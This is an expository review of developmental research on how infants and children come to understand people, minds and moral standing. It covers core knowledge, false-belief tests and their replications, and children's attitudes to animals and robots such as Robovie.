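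Luca Bonatti and colleagues proposed in 2002 that infants single out humans as a kind very early, before they sort most other things into kinds. Their evidence comes from a test in which two different objects come out from behind a screen one at a time, so that the infant never sees both together. The screen then drops to show either one object or two. With most pairs of toys, such as a truck and a duck, infants find one object no more surprising than two, apparently because they don't infer from the difference between the toys that there must be two. But ten-month-olds did expect two objects when one was a doll's head and the other a toy dog's head.

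This is good evidence that ten-month-olds treat humanlike things as special, but weaker evidence about how infants start out. A ten-month-old has spent most of her waking life with people and could have learned the category from them. Spelke can accept the finding if the category is learned in this way. Even an innate category of humans would not be a concept of a person, since infants in the experiments by Thomas and colleagues expected puppets to call to them and to care about their parents.

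### Two ways of seeing the same person

Spelke's evidence that the two systems compete comes from events that involve both. In a study she published with Jonathan Beier in 2012, infants watched two people stand side by side and turn to each other to talk. After the two swapped places, ten-month-olds expected each person to turn in the opposite direction from before, so that they faced each other again. Younger infants were no more surprised when a person turned away from the one he was talking to than when he turned toward them.

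Infants also respond differently to friendly behaviour when it involves an object. At nine months, they smile at someone who copies their aimless gestures, but not at someone who copies what they do with a toy. At ten months, they accept toys more readily from someone whose speech or singing suggests that the person belongs to their social world, whereas younger infants take toys from anyone.

The smiling is the most useful of these findings because the same infants enjoy one kind of imitation and ignore the other. In the other findings, younger infants failed, but they may have failed because they lacked the concept or just because they found the scene hard to follow.

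Other evidence suggests that Spelke's date of ten months is too late. According to *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, nine-month-olds process an object differently when they share attention to it with someone else, or when they watch two other people share attention to it. Spelke's dates are approximate, so a month's difference is not a serious problem for her. Some researchers who commented on her book argue for a much earlier date. Grossmann, for example, argues from brain responses that young infants already recognise when two people are attending to the same thing. Spelke says the brain studies make a stronger case than the behavioural ones, but points out that direct gaze, shifts of gaze and moving objects each attract attention on their own. Researchers can't yet tell from the recordings whether infants are responding to these cues or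 understand shared attention.

Another objection is that the conflict between the two ways of seeing people never goes away. When one character takes something from another who doesn't react, adults and infants both tend to interpret the event as the first character getting hold of an object, and ignore the second. Critics who cite this finding argue that adults surely have the concept of a social agent, so the same difficulty in infants can't be a sign that they lack it. They think some events are hard for anyone to interpret. If a woman helps a man open a box, she may be showing that she likes him, she may want the box open, or she may want him to get what he wants. An infant who settles on one of the first two explanations will miss the third, even if capable of understanding it.

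Spelke does not address this point directly in her published reply, though her theory allows an answer. She holds that core knowledge stays the same throughout life, and had already suggested that the two systems may compete in adults too. Adults would then have a learned concept of a social agent alongside two core systems that still interfere with each other. But if people who have the concept can still experience this competition, Spelke can't treat signs of it in an eight-month-old as proof that the concept is missing.

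Spelke and her critics also disagree about whether young infants understand helping. She thinks that an infant who looks at or reaches for a helpful puppet may see it as a more effective agent, or find it more interesting, without understanding that it meant to help.

### How language might bring the two together

When a mother says "Look, a duck" to her nine-month-old, she is addressing the baby and also talking about an object. Spelke thinks that infants come to hear such remarks as invitations to share an experience of something, and that this helps them see that a single action can be both social and about an object.

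There is some evidence that infants of about this age use words this way. In a variation on the test with the screen, an adult spoke as each object appeared. If she said "Look, a truck" and then "Look, a duck", infants expected two objects behind the screen. They did not expect two when she said "Look, a toy" both times, or when she only said "Look at this". They apparently took her choice of noun as information about what she was showing them.

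The change at twelve months also depends on the fact that people can use different words for the same thing. A parent may call the same pet "animal", "dog" or "Fido". Spelke suggests that infants notice this and conclude that people can experience one thing in different ways. Pointing could hardly teach them this, since someone might make the same gesture toward a duck on a pond to mean the bird, the family pet or the arrival of spring.

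Spelke thinks that language causes these changes rather than just accompanying them. On her view, a core system works partly by simulating what the things it represents will do, which takes up attention. Words take up less, and a sentence can combine ideas from two systems that an infant can't use at the same time. Languages also preserve distinctions that earlier speakers found useful, and people tend to talk about what matters at the moment. Learning a language therefore helps a child work out which of countless possible concepts to use.

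Spelke reports that infants know a little about the meanings of common words at six months but don't master them until about fourteen months. This is awkward for her claim that language gives infants a new view of people at ten months, because a shaky grasp of words would have to be enough. She could reply that the form of a remark matters more than the noun in it, and that babies can recognise an invitation to look before they are sure what the noun means. *Infants' expectations about gestures and actions in third-party interactions* reports that fourteen-month-olds who watch one person gesture to another expect the second to respond. This fits Spelke's timetable, but it would also fit any theory on which infants understand communication by early in the second year.

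The psychologist Sandra Waxman argues in her commentary that language affects thought much earlier than Spelke allows. At three months, infants are better at forming categories of objects if they hear speech while looking at them. Hearing the calls of other primates or watching sign language also helps, but backwards speech and musical tones don't. By six months, only their native language has this effect. By seven months, infants look for what several things have in common if they hear one name for all of them, and for differences if they hear a different name for each. Spelke replies that at three months, speech and lemur calls may simply alert infants to something worth examining. But if Waxman is right, a link between language and thought exists long before ten months, and Spelke needs to explain why that link takes so long to affect how infants see people.

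Other critics argue that if a child needs competent speakers around her to acquire the concept of a social agent, someone must first have acquired it without them. Many animals also feed their young and recognise offers of food, apparently without language. And language doesn't obviously teach an infant to distinguish helping someone from cooperating for mutual benefit, since the sentences describing the two can be very similar.

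Spelke allows for some learning without language. She thinks an infant could notice, for example, that when a certain aunt smiles at her, a toy usually follows. In Spelke's view, this would give the infant a weaker understanding of social agents, as individuals whose gestures and actions go together in predictable ways. She regrets that her book did not consider how such learning might combine with language.

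### Mandler's single system

Mandler proposes that infants need only one general mechanism, not two specialised systems or an innate idea of an agent. Infants use it to attend to objects, especially moving ones, and to summarise what the objects do as simple spatial sketches. It uses a short list of ideas, such as a thing, a path, the start and end of a path, contact, and a link between two movements. In her account, these are enough for a first concept of an animal as a thing that, unlike a chair, starts moving without anything touching it and interacts with other things from a distance.

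A first concept of a goal needs only a little more, and it doesn't include the idea of a mind. If something starts moving by itself, keeps heading towards one object and stops against it, infants treat it as going to that object. Mandler points out that five-month-olds do this even when the moving thing is a box.

Mandler estimates that infants begin to add the feeling of effort, which comes from their own bodies, to their idea of a goal at eight to ten months. A baby who reaches for a bottle and fails to get it may notice the feeling of trying, which she has no reason to notice when she succeeds. She can make sense of the feeling because she already has the idea of a path that didn't reach its end. By twelve or thirteen months, infants understand that a person with covered eyes can't see. They form concepts of beliefs and emotions much later, with the help of language, because a belief or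 an emotion such as sadness can't be sketched spatially.

These ages are close to Spelke's ten and twelve months, so we can't tell from the ages alone whether Mandler or Spelke is right. They disagree about the causes. Mandler thinks infants first begin to understand intention through the experience of trying and failing, and that language becomes essential only for later ideas about the mind.

Carey objects that no analysis of movement could yield the idea of an intention. Mandler agrees, and says this is why feelings are needed. But the feeling of trying is the baby's own, and Mandler says less about how the baby comes to attribute it to others. *Contingency Is Not Enough* (Beier and Carey, 2013) also suggests that infants don't see something as an agent just because it interacts with someone. Infants of twelve to thirteen months watched an unfamiliar object respond to an experimenter as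 if the two were having a conversation. Whether they saw the object as an agent depended partly on how the experimenter behaved towards it. This finding limits what Mandler's idea of a link can explain, but it doesn't refute her account, in which infants' first concept of an animal also requires that the thing start moving by itself.

The experiments on imitation are harder for Mandler to explain. Four-month-olds are interested in those who copy others, and twelve-month-olds use copying to predict who will respond to distress. Mandler could say that infants have learned that crying brings certain people closer, which is a fact about paths, but that would not explain why they use copying to predict which people will come. The human-first proposal is also hard to reconcile with one of Mandler's findings. Infants of nine to fourteen months who saw someone give a toy dog a drink were just as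 willing to repeat the action with a cat or a rabbit. If infants group animals so broadly, it is surprising that ten-month-olds distinguish so sharply between a doll's head and a dog's.

### What infants know about themselves

Mandler gives the infant's own experience a large role, and several of Spelke's commentators complain that *What Babies Know* gives it almost none. Berke and Jara-Ettinger, and Gweon and Zhu, point out that the book treats babies as observers of a world they seem not to belong to. Yet a baby is also an object that can't pass through walls, an agent who can kick a mobile to make it swing, and a social being whom other people smile at. This omission affects Spelke's explanation of the Velcro mittens. If practice with her own hand teaches a baby what another person's hand can do, the baby must already see the two hands as the same kind of thing, and core knowledge as Spelke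 describes it doesn't explain how.

Spelke agrees that this omission "is not minor". She tentatively proposes that explicit knowledge of oneself is learned. Adults who see a magician make a coin vanish assume that they missed something, but one-year-olds who see an object behave impossibly test the object, which suggests that they are not yet thinking about the limits of their own perception. Spelke leaves open whether a more basic, implicit sense of self is present at birth or develops during infancy.

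The same uncertainty affects the study with the parent and the puppets. Spelke notes that an infant who sees a puppet comfort her mother might learn that she herself is close to the puppet, that the puppet is close to her, or that all three belong together. Only the first is mainly about herself. A child's concept of a person is incomplete until she counts herself as one, and we have so far learned little from looking times about when that happens.

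### How to test whether language causes the change

If infants who know more words at ten months also understand giving and pointing better, that would not prove that learning words improves their understanding. Talkative parents may also play more with their children, and infants who already see people as social agents may find words easier to learn.

A randomised experiment would avoid this problem. Researchers could ask the parents of several hundred eight-month-olds to spend ten minutes a day showing their baby objects, with plenty of eye contact and pointing. Half of these parents would name each object ("Look, a duck"), and the other half would talk just as much without nouns ("Look at this, look here"). A comparison group of parents would get no instructions. Over the next few months, experimenters who didn't know which group an infant belonged to would test all the infants without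 speech. They could use new people and objects to see whether the infants follow a point, distinguish an offer from other movements, and expect two people in conversation to face each other. If Spelke is right about naming, the infants who heard the names should pass these tests earlier than the others. If both instructed groups improved equally, and more than the comparison group, shared attention would be the more likely cause.

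If there were no difference, the result would be hard to interpret, because most babies already hear many nouns a day. Researchers could also study deaf infants whose parents don't sign, a comparison they could not ethically create. If these infants came to understand giving and shared attention at the usual age without access to a language, language could not be necessary for the first change. If they were late, researchers would still have to check that difficulties in playing together hadn't caused the delay, perhaps by comparing them with deaf infants who have signing parents and spend as much time in shared play.

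Some deaf children who have no access to a conventional language invent a system of gestures, known as homesign. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow cites them against Spelke's claim that children have to learn a language from others to get beyond core knowledge. Spelke says that if these children come to understand actions such as giving as their invented language develops, then Goldin-Meadow is right that what matters is having a language, however children get it. Spelke still expects them to be slower to learn the concepts of their culture.

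Brain recordings might show whether infants have acquired a new idea of people or only learned more about what people do. Spelke describes a 2023 study in which researchers played sequences of four or twelve tones to three-month-olds who were resting or asleep, and recorded their brain activity from 256 sensors on the head. A computer program learned to tell from the recordings which number an infant had heard. It then recognised the same numbers when the infants were awake and looking at pictures. Researchers could train a similar program on infants' responses to purely social gestures and to actions on objects, and then show the infants someone giving a toy to someone else. On Spelke's account, the program should find one pattern or the other in a younger infant, and signs of both together in an older one. Adding these recordings to the randomised experiment would test the order of events.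 If the combined pattern appeared earlier in infants whose parents had named things for them, that would be strong evidence that language helps to cause the change.

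## How children come to understand minds

On Spelke's account, one-year-olds are beginning to understand that two people can experience the same thing differently. They may not yet understand that a person can be wrong. A girl who understands this can explain that her brother is reaching into a biscuit tin she has secretly emptied because he thinks there are still biscuits in it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain and predict what people do from what they want, know and believe. Dörrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) call ascribing false beliefs the litmus test for understanding subjectivity, and much of the research has concentrated on it.

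Beliefs are only a small part of mental life. People also get hungry, feel embarrassed and remember birthdays. Other researchers have asked which of these abilities children and adults think go together, and which beings they think have them.

### Where will Sally look?

In the usual version of the marble test, a doll named Sally leaves the room and doesn't see another doll move her marble from a basket to a box. When an experimenter asks where Sally will look for it, four-year-olds typically say the basket and can explain why (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005, *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?*). Most three-year-olds say the box.

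To answer "the basket", a child must work out where Sally thinks the marble is, even though the child knows Sally is wrong. A child who understood only that Sally doesn't know where the marble is would have no reason to choose one place over the other. Three-year-olds tend to answer as if Sally knew what they know. They aren't guessing, because guessers would say "the basket" half the time.

Smith-Flores and Feigenson (2021) write in *Preschoolers represent others' false beliefs about emotions* that children become able to report other people's false beliefs between the ages of three and five. They conclude from their own experiments that preschoolers can also keep track of other people's mistaken beliefs about feelings, such as thinking that a friend is still upset after she has cheered up.

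Children show other signs of the same understanding at about the same time. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) point out in *Replications of implicit theory of mind tasks with varying representational demands* that children in their fourth year first explain people's past actions by false beliefs and first talk unprompted about differing beliefs. If three-year-olds failed only because the question about Sally confused them, we might expect them to mention such beliefs earlier in ordinary conversation.

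But early results hinted that the question does hide some of what children understand. When an experimenter told the story and only wondered aloud where the character would look, most three-year-olds and even some two-year-olds looked at the correct place. This suggested trying a test without words.

### The watermelon experiment

Onishi and Baillargeon tested 56 infants aged about fifteen months. Each infant watched a woman hide a toy slice of watermelon in a green box, next to a yellow one, and then reach into the green box twice more. In one version, the slice then slid into the yellow box while the woman was behind closed doors. She then opened the doors and reached into one of the boxes. Infants looked longer when she reached into the yellow box, where the slice was, than when she reached into the green one.

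By itself, this might mean only that infants expected her to do what she had always done. So in another version, the woman watched the slice move to the yellow box and closed her window, and then the slice moved back to the green box. She now falsely believed it was in the yellow one. Infants looked longer if she reached into the green box, even though the slice was there and she had reached there every time before. They therefore weren't simply expecting her to go where the slice was or to repeat herself. In two further versions, she was right about where the slice was, and infants again looked longer when she reached into the other box.

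The effect was very large. From the published test statistic for the 28 infants in the false-belief versions (F = 16.69), we estimate that infants who saw the unexpected reach looked longer by about 1.5 standard deviations (2 × √16.69 / √28). The average in Kunin and colleagues' pooled studies of unexpected events was 0.29. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide. Only seven infants saw each combination of belief and reach, and very large effects in very small groups often shrink when someone repeats the experiment.

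Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that fifteen-month-old infants already understand, in a simple and implicit way, that people act on beliefs and that these beliefs may be false. The two researchers assume that children are born with a system for interpreting behaviour in terms of goals, perceptions and beliefs, and mainly have to learn which mental states lead to which actions. The psychologist Alan Leslie shares this nativist view, and wrote in *Developmental parallels in understanding minds and bodies* (2005) that the finding, if correct, lent it "dramatic new support".

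### Three leaner explanations

In *False belief in infancy*, Heyes reviews more than twenty experiments of this kind and argues that none requires infants to know anything about beliefs. On her view, infants look longer at whatever differs more from what they have just seen and remembered. These differences can be in colours, shapes and movements, which in these experiments change along with the actor's beliefs.

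Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested in 2005 that infants might instead follow a rule about behaviour. Infants who have often watched people look for things could have learned that people search for an object where they last saw it. This rule gives the right answer in every version of the watermelon experiment without involving beliefs. Onishi and Baillargeon reply that infants can also predict where someone will search when she never saw the object disappear and must work out its location from clues. Explaining this with rules would require a separate rule for every kind of clue.

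Perner and Ruffman also said that we credit four-year-olds with understanding false beliefs only because they can show that understanding in many situations. Scott and Baillargeon (2009) responded with experiments on false beliefs about what an object is, rather than where it is, and reported that eighteen-month-olds can attribute these too.

The third explanation, which credits infants with more understanding, is that they recognise when someone is unaware of a change but don't work out what she thinks instead. A toddler whose father didn't see his keys fall behind the sofa would know that he doesn't know where they are, but would not predict where he will look. Powell and colleagues point out that looking-time results should differ under this explanation. Infants who attribute a false belief to the woman should look longer when she reaches for the toy's real location. Infants who only recognise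 that she is unaware should look equally long at both reaches, since neither would surprise them.

Onishi and Baillargeon's infants did not look equally long, so if their result is sound, awareness alone can't explain it. The case against that explanation therefore depends largely on whether other researchers get the same result.

### The failed replications

Powell and colleagues, including Susan Carey, wanted to know whether infants who did well on such tests went on to do well on the marble test. They had to get the infant tests working first, and hadn't planned to publish replications. In two large samples of infants about eighteen months old, they found no sign that infants expected a person to act on her false belief. The infants looked about equally long at both outcomes, as the awareness account predicts. The researchers also found no evidence that some infants understood false beliefs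 and others didn't, which could have produced the same average.

Their tests used slightly different displays from the originals and showed each infant both outcomes instead of one, which could have weakened the effect. But one would hope that an ability infants use in everyday life could survive changes of that size.

They had more success with a test of helping. A woman put a toy tiger in a box and left. While she was out, an accomplice moved it to a second box and locked both. The woman came back and tugged at the lid of the first box. Of 94 toddlers aged seventeen to twenty months, 59 helped by going to the box with the tiger in it instead of the one she was pulling at. This is more than would be expected by chance, and a toddler who realised that she was looking for the tiger in the wrong place might do the same.

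A toddler who knew only that the woman was unaware of the move could do the same by assuming that she wanted the tiger, wherever it was. Powell and colleagues also left out the condition in which the woman sees the tiger moved. In another laboratory, slightly more than half of toddlers went to the box with the toy even when the woman knew where it was, though more did so when she didn't. We can therefore learn little from the comparison with chance about what these 94 toddlers understood. Powell and colleagues did fully reproduce a different finding, that two-year-olds are sensitive to other people's ignorance.

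Researchers have had similar trouble with anticipatory looking, in which they record where a child looks just before someone acts. In an influential 2007 study, Southgate, Senju and Csibra reported that two-year-olds looked towards the place where a person with a false belief was about to search. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Karman and colleagues (2021) repeated the study as closely as they could with 160 children aged 24 to 26 months, using the original films. Two of the original researchers took part. Only about half of the children looked to the correct place even in the practice scenes, where they didn't need to think about the person's beliefs. So the experiment couldn't show whether the children understood false beliefs, and the result cast doubt on the method.

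In 2018, Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies of non-verbal tests, some of them with adults. Complete and partial failures together outnumbered full successes. That same year, Poulin-Dubois, Rakoczy and colleagues called it "very much an open question" whether infants have a rich theory of mind. They wrote this in *Do infants understand false beliefs?*, part of a debate with Baillargeon and two researchers who shared her view.

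Some later evidence favours the mentalist side. In *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022), fifteen-month-olds watched a character who wanted one of two toys, each in its own box. Someone switched the toys while the character was away. Two helpers then each opened a different box for the character. If the helpers had seen the switch, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. If they hadn't, toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where the wanted toy used to be. Awareness alone doesn't explain this preference, because a helper who merely doesn't know where a toy is has no reason to try one box over the other. The rule that people go where they last saw a thing could still explain it, if toddlers also like those who seem to be trying to fetch the right toy.

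### ManyBabies 2

ManyBabies, the network that tested infants' preference for helpers, is also studying theory of mind, in a collaboration that includes supporters and critics of the early findings. The preprint *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports its first results, on whether toddlers distinguish someone who knows where a thing is from someone who doesn't. This is a simpler question than whether they understand false beliefs, which the collaboration has not tested yet.

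The full manuscript is in the doctoral thesis of one of the researchers, Zimmer (2025), *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*. In their cartoon, a bear chases a mouse, which runs through a forked tunnel and hides in one of two boxes, one at each exit. The bear follows it into the tunnel and is out of sight for four seconds, while the experimenters record which exit the viewer looks at. After four rounds, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear either watches the mouse move or has left through a door at the back and sees none of this.

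Forty-seven laboratories contributed data from 521 toddlers, aged 18 to 27 months, and 703 adults. Both groups looked ahead to the correct exit in the first four rounds, which viewers of many earlier films had not done. The table gives the estimated share of looking time spent on the exit nearest the mouse in the first test round, excluding time spent looking at neither exit. Someone looking at random would score 50%.

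| | Bear saw the mouse move | Bear missed it | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% | 20 points lower (15 to 26) |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% | 10 points higher (3 to 17) |

Adults did roughly what the researchers predicted. But when the bear had missed the move, they looked more at the wrong exit, as if they expected the bear to make a mistake, when its ignorance only gave them reason to expect a guess. Toddlers did the reverse of what the researchers predicted. They looked more towards the mouse when the bear couldn't have known where it was than when the bear could. The data were about 21 times as likely under a statistical model that included a difference between the two conditions as under one that didn't. The toddlers' first looks showed the same pattern, but were only weak evidence of a difference.

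Nobody knows why. Toddlers may have lost track of the bear, since they mostly watched the mouse while it moved, whereas adults often glanced back and forth between the two. They may also have grown bored in the condition where the bear sees everything, which resembled the first four rounds. Neither suggestion explains very well why they did better in the condition that should have been harder. The researchers also suggest that the toddlers expected the mouse to give the bear a hint so that the game could go on, which would credit them with much more understanding. Results did not clearly differ by age between 18 and 27 months, and toddlers who had anticipated well in the earlier rounds showed the same pattern as the others.

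The result casts doubt on anticipatory looking as a way to study toddlers' understanding of belief. It is weaker evidence that toddlers can't distinguish knowledge from ignorance, because they do so in other tests. In another of Zimmer's studies, children of 27 and 36 months watched two characters point to different boxes while a narrator said that one character "knows" the object is in there and the other "thinks" so. Both age groups preferred the box chosen by the character who "knows". Children don't reliably distinguish the two words in spoken tests until they are four or five. A two-year-old may simply have learned that people say "know" when they turn out to be right.

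### What would decide between the explanations

Repeating the watermelon experiment in many laboratories, with a plan fixed in advance, would help test the awareness account. If several hundred infants looked equally long at both reaches in the false-belief versions but not in the true-belief ones, awareness would be the better explanation. If they instead looked longer when the woman reached for the toy's real location, that would count against the awareness account, but the infants might still be following a rule or responding to novelty.

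To rule those out, researchers need infants who see the same events but have reason to draw different conclusions about what someone believes. In 2011, Atsushi Senju and colleagues let some eighteen-month-olds try on an ordinary blindfold and others a trick one that looked just as solid but could be seen through. All the infants then watched someone move a toy while a woman wore a blindfold. Only those who had worn the ordinary blindfold seemed to expect her to search in the wrong place.

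All the infants saw the same scene, so neither visual novelty nor a rule about where people were facing could explain the difference. The infants must have used what they had learned about blindfolds from their own experience. This would also be evidence that they see themselves and the woman as the same kind of thing, which Spelke's commentators found missing from her account. But Senju and colleagues used anticipatory looking, so the experiment needs repeating, preferably with a different measure, such as how long infants look after the woman has chosen a place or how much their pupils widen. The ManyBabies team has begun follow-up studies with such measures.

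Even a clear success wouldn't show that a fifteen-month-old has the same concept of belief as a four-year-old. She might track where people think toys are but be unable to think about a belief that nobody is about to act on, or to say why two people disagree.

### Body, heart and mind

Researchers who study false beliefs start with a mental state that adults consider important and ask when children understand it. In a 2017 paper, the psychologists Kara Weisman, Carol Dweck and Ellen Markman started instead from people's judgments about a wide range of abilities. They gave American adults a list of forty, such as feeling pain, remembering things and feeling guilty, and asked to what extent a particular being, such as a beetle or a robot, was capable of each.

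They then looked for groups of answers that rose and fell together. Someone who thinks beetles can get hungry is likely to think they can feel pain as well, but may have any opinion about whether they can remember. Factor analysis explains such patterns by a small number of underlying variables, called factors:

answer = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + … + a part specific to that question

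A loading measures how closely a question is tied to a factor. Suppose the questions about hunger and pain both depend on a single factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7. Their answers should then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56. If the question about remembering depends only on a second factor, unrelated to the first, its correlation with hunger should be zero. The computer starts with the actual correlations and finds the loadings that would best reproduce them.

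Weisman and her colleagues found three factors, which they called "body", "heart" and "mind". Body included hunger, pain and tiredness. Heart included pride, embarrassment and guilt, along with telling right from wrong. Mind included remembering things, detecting sounds and working towards a goal. People thought that a robot had a good deal of mind and hardly any body, that a beetle had plenty of body, and that neither had much heart.

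An influential 2007 study by Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner had found only two dimensions, experience and agency. Gray and her colleagues had people compare characters such as a baby, a dog, a robot and God, and analysed how the characters differed. Weisman and her colleagues instead analysed which abilities people tended to attribute together to the same being. Both findings can be right, because the main differences between characters such as a baby and God needn't match the way people divide up mental life.

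The best evidence on children comes from a 2021 study by Weisman and colleagues. They asked 711 adults and 693 children aged six to twelve in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu simple questions, such as whether beetles get hungry or feel love. In all five countries, abilities such as thinking and remembering formed a separate group from bodily sensations in both children's and adults' answers.

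Participants were much less consistent about the heart. Depending on their country and age group, they grouped emotions and social abilities with the body, with the mind, or separately. So although children everywhere may come to separate thinking from bodily feeling, they seem to learn from the people around them how to classify love and shame. This matters for wellbeing because loneliness and hurt feelings are among the most common ways a child's life can go badly. A child might expect any animal that eats to feel sadness if they group it with hunger, but only clever animals if they group it with thinking.

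Factor analysis can only find patterns in answers to the questions researchers asked, and the researchers chose the names of the factors. The youngest children were six, well past the age at which most children pass the marble test, so we can't tell from this study whether the division between body and mind is there from the start or children learn it in their first few years, for example from the way adults talk.

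### Robots and talking devices

Machines are a useful test of how children put these abilities together, because a machine can talk without eating or growing. In a 2012 study, Peter Kahn and colleagues had 90 children aged nine, twelve and fifteen spend about a quarter of an hour with a humanoid robot called Robovie. Most of them said afterwards that it was intelligent and had feelings. But Robovie chatted fluently because a hidden operator controlled it, so their answers show more about how children respond to convincing behaviour than about what they think of ordinary machines.

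In 2023, Teresa Flanagan and colleagues interviewed 127 American children aged four to eleven about Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, the Roomba vacuum cleaner and a small humanoid robot called Nao. The children's answers fell into three groups, two about mental life (having experiences and having a mind) and one about how people should treat the machines. Children of all ages said the machines had some of these features, but older children granted them fewer. The children also distinguished between the devices in ways that reflected what each could do.

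The decline with age suggests that young children readily attribute minds to machines at first, then learn what machines lack. But older children may just be repeating what adults tell them, such as that Alexa is only a computer. To test this, a researcher could describe an unfamiliar device, tell children a few facts about what is inside it and what it does, and ask them to predict the rest, including whether it has feelings. Children who had memorised an answer about machines would say it has no feelings whatever the facts were, while those who had a theory would change their answers when the facts changed. Alexa's conversation was fairly limited when Flanagan and colleagues did their interviews, so a child who talks to a modern chatbot about her day may judge it differently.

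### From having a mind to being a person

Children who pass the marble test understand that other people have their own view of the world and act on it even when it's wrong. Children's answers to questions about beetles and robots show that they also expect certain abilities to occur together, so they can guess a good deal about an unfamiliar creature from a single fact about it. Both this understanding and this expectation are part of an adult's concept of a person.

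However, neither kind of test covers children's understanding of particular individuals. The questionnaires are about what robots or dogs can do in general, and any doll that had left the room could take Sally's place. But a child's idea of her grandmother includes that she is the same woman who taught her to swim last summer, and that somebody else's grandmother with all the same abilities could not replace her.

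The tests also provide little evidence about how children understand wellbeing. A child may agree that a beetle feels pain when someone steps on it, but may not have considered whether the pain is bad for the beetle or whether anyone should care.

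## How children decide who matters morally

A child who thinks people shouldn't step on beetles, for the beetles' own sake, gives beetles moral standing. Most adults give people full standing, animals less, and machines none.

Marshall and Wilks (2025) argue in *When development constricts our moral circle* that children's moral concern narrows in several ways as they get older. Younger children are more likely than older ones to judge that animals, and people who are socially or physically distant from them, deserve help or protection.

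Moral standing is hard to measure because people have other reasons for treating things well. A girl may think it is wrong to throw away a computer, but only because it was expensive. A boy may save his dog rather than a stranger because he loves the dog, without believing that the stranger matters less.

### Two sinking boats

Wilks, Caviola, Kahane and Bloom (2021) compared children's choices with adults' in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*. They asked 207 American children aged five to nine which of two sinking boats to save, and let them answer that they couldn't decide. Nobody on board could swim. The children chose between people and dogs, and between people and pigs. One boat always held a single passenger, and the other held one, two, ten or a hundred. The researchers also asked 222 adults the same questions online.

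With one passenger in each boat, they answered as follows:

| | Saved the human | Saved the animal | Couldn't decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children, human or dog | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Adults, human or dog | 85% | 8% | 7% |
| Children, human or pig | 57% | 18% | 25% |
| Adults, human or pig | 93% | 3% | 4% |

When the choice was between one person and a hundred dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while 61% of the adults still saved the person. Most children also saved ten pigs rather than one person. (Wilks and Caviola write in their abstract that "almost all" adults chose one human over even a hundred dogs or pigs, which is too strong for the dogs.)

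They also combined each participant's choices into a score, from about −15 for always favouring the animals to 15 for always favouring humans. A choice counted for log₂(2x) points, where x was the number of passengers in the fuller boat. Saving one person rather than ten dogs earned 4.3 points, and saving one person rather than a hundred earned 7.6. Children averaged 0.2 for dogs and 4.6 for pigs, while adults averaged 9.9 and 12.3. The children's scores for dogs had a standard deviation of 6.7, so many children must have clearly favoured either dogs or humans, although their average was close to zero.

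The results stayed the same when the researchers left out children who had saved ten plates rather than one person and so might simply have been picking the larger number. A preference for larger numbers also can't explain the choices between one human and one dog.

Some children might have saved the animals they liked best without thinking it was right. To check this, the researchers asked 61 more children, aged seven to nine, what "Mr. X", who always does the right thing, would do. These children favoured humans slightly more than the earlier group did, with averages of 1.7 for dogs and 5.2 for pigs, but far less than adults did. Their answers may still reflect their own preferences, since a child who is fond of dogs may assume that a good man would be too.

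### From the inner circle to the outer one

A choice between two boats forces children to rank lives, but most children will never face one. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) instead asked children how much they cared about different things. At an Australian science museum, 151 children aged four to ten placed 24 pictures on a mat marked with three circles. The inner circle was for things they really cared about, the middle one for things they cared about a little, and the outer one for things they didn't care about at all. The pictures included family members, foreign children, sick people, villains, pets, farm animals, trees and plates.

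Older children did not care more overall than younger ones. They put fewer things in the outer circle, but they also put fewer in the inner one. This may mean that concern becomes more finely graded with age, or only that four-year-olds tend to use the ends of any scale.

Older children cared more than younger children about trees, sick children and people in wheelchairs, and less about cats. They also put humans further ahead of other living things. Children cared more about family than about other members of their own group, and more about their own group than about outsiders, with no sign that these gaps changed with age. Children of all ages cared less about villains than about objects such as plates.

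Caring about someone is different from thinking that they have moral standing, because people can care more about their own mother than a stranger's without thinking that the stranger's mother matters less. Neldner, Wilks and colleagues partly address this difference in *I May Not Like You, but I Still Care*, arguing that children distinguish moral concern from related attitudes. Children who cared more about humans also gave slightly more of their six stickers to other children (a correlation of 0.17 after allowing for age), but concern for animals and plants was unrelated to how many they gave.

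The boat study found no clear change between the ages of five and nine, possibly because the two tasks measure different things or because the change during these years is small. In either case, the larger change seems to come later. In *How do children value animals?*, Neldner and Wilks (2022) conclude from existing research that the moral standing people give animals falls in late childhood and keeps falling through adolescence into adulthood.

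Farm animals are useful for studying this change, because adults give many of them a moral standing low enough to permit eating them. *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age* reports that British children aged nine to eleven found eating animals less acceptable than adults did, thought that people should treat pigs better, and were more likely to call farm animals "pets" than "food". Children of that age are old enough to know that meat comes from animals, so ignorance is unlikely to explain their views fully.

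### The robot in the closet

Robots are a different case, because adults mostly agree that they have no moral standing. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) asked whether children who had just made friends with Robovie, the robot from the previous section, would object if someone mistreated it. The children were from Seattle and met Robovie in 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*.

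Robovie showed each child an aquarium, asked for help with a ball that was in its way, and played a guessing game. It also asked for a hug, and 94% of the children gave it one. During Robovie's turn to guess, a second experimenter came in and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this was unfair because it hadn't finished its turn. The experimenter answered that it was just a robot, and Robovie said this hurt its feelings. As she led it away by the arm, it said it was scared of the dark and begged her to stop.

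In the interviews that followed, 54% of the children said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet. Almost all (98%) said this about a person in a similar situation, and none said it about a broom. The share who said it about Robovie was 57% at age nine, 70% at twelve and 37% at fifteen.

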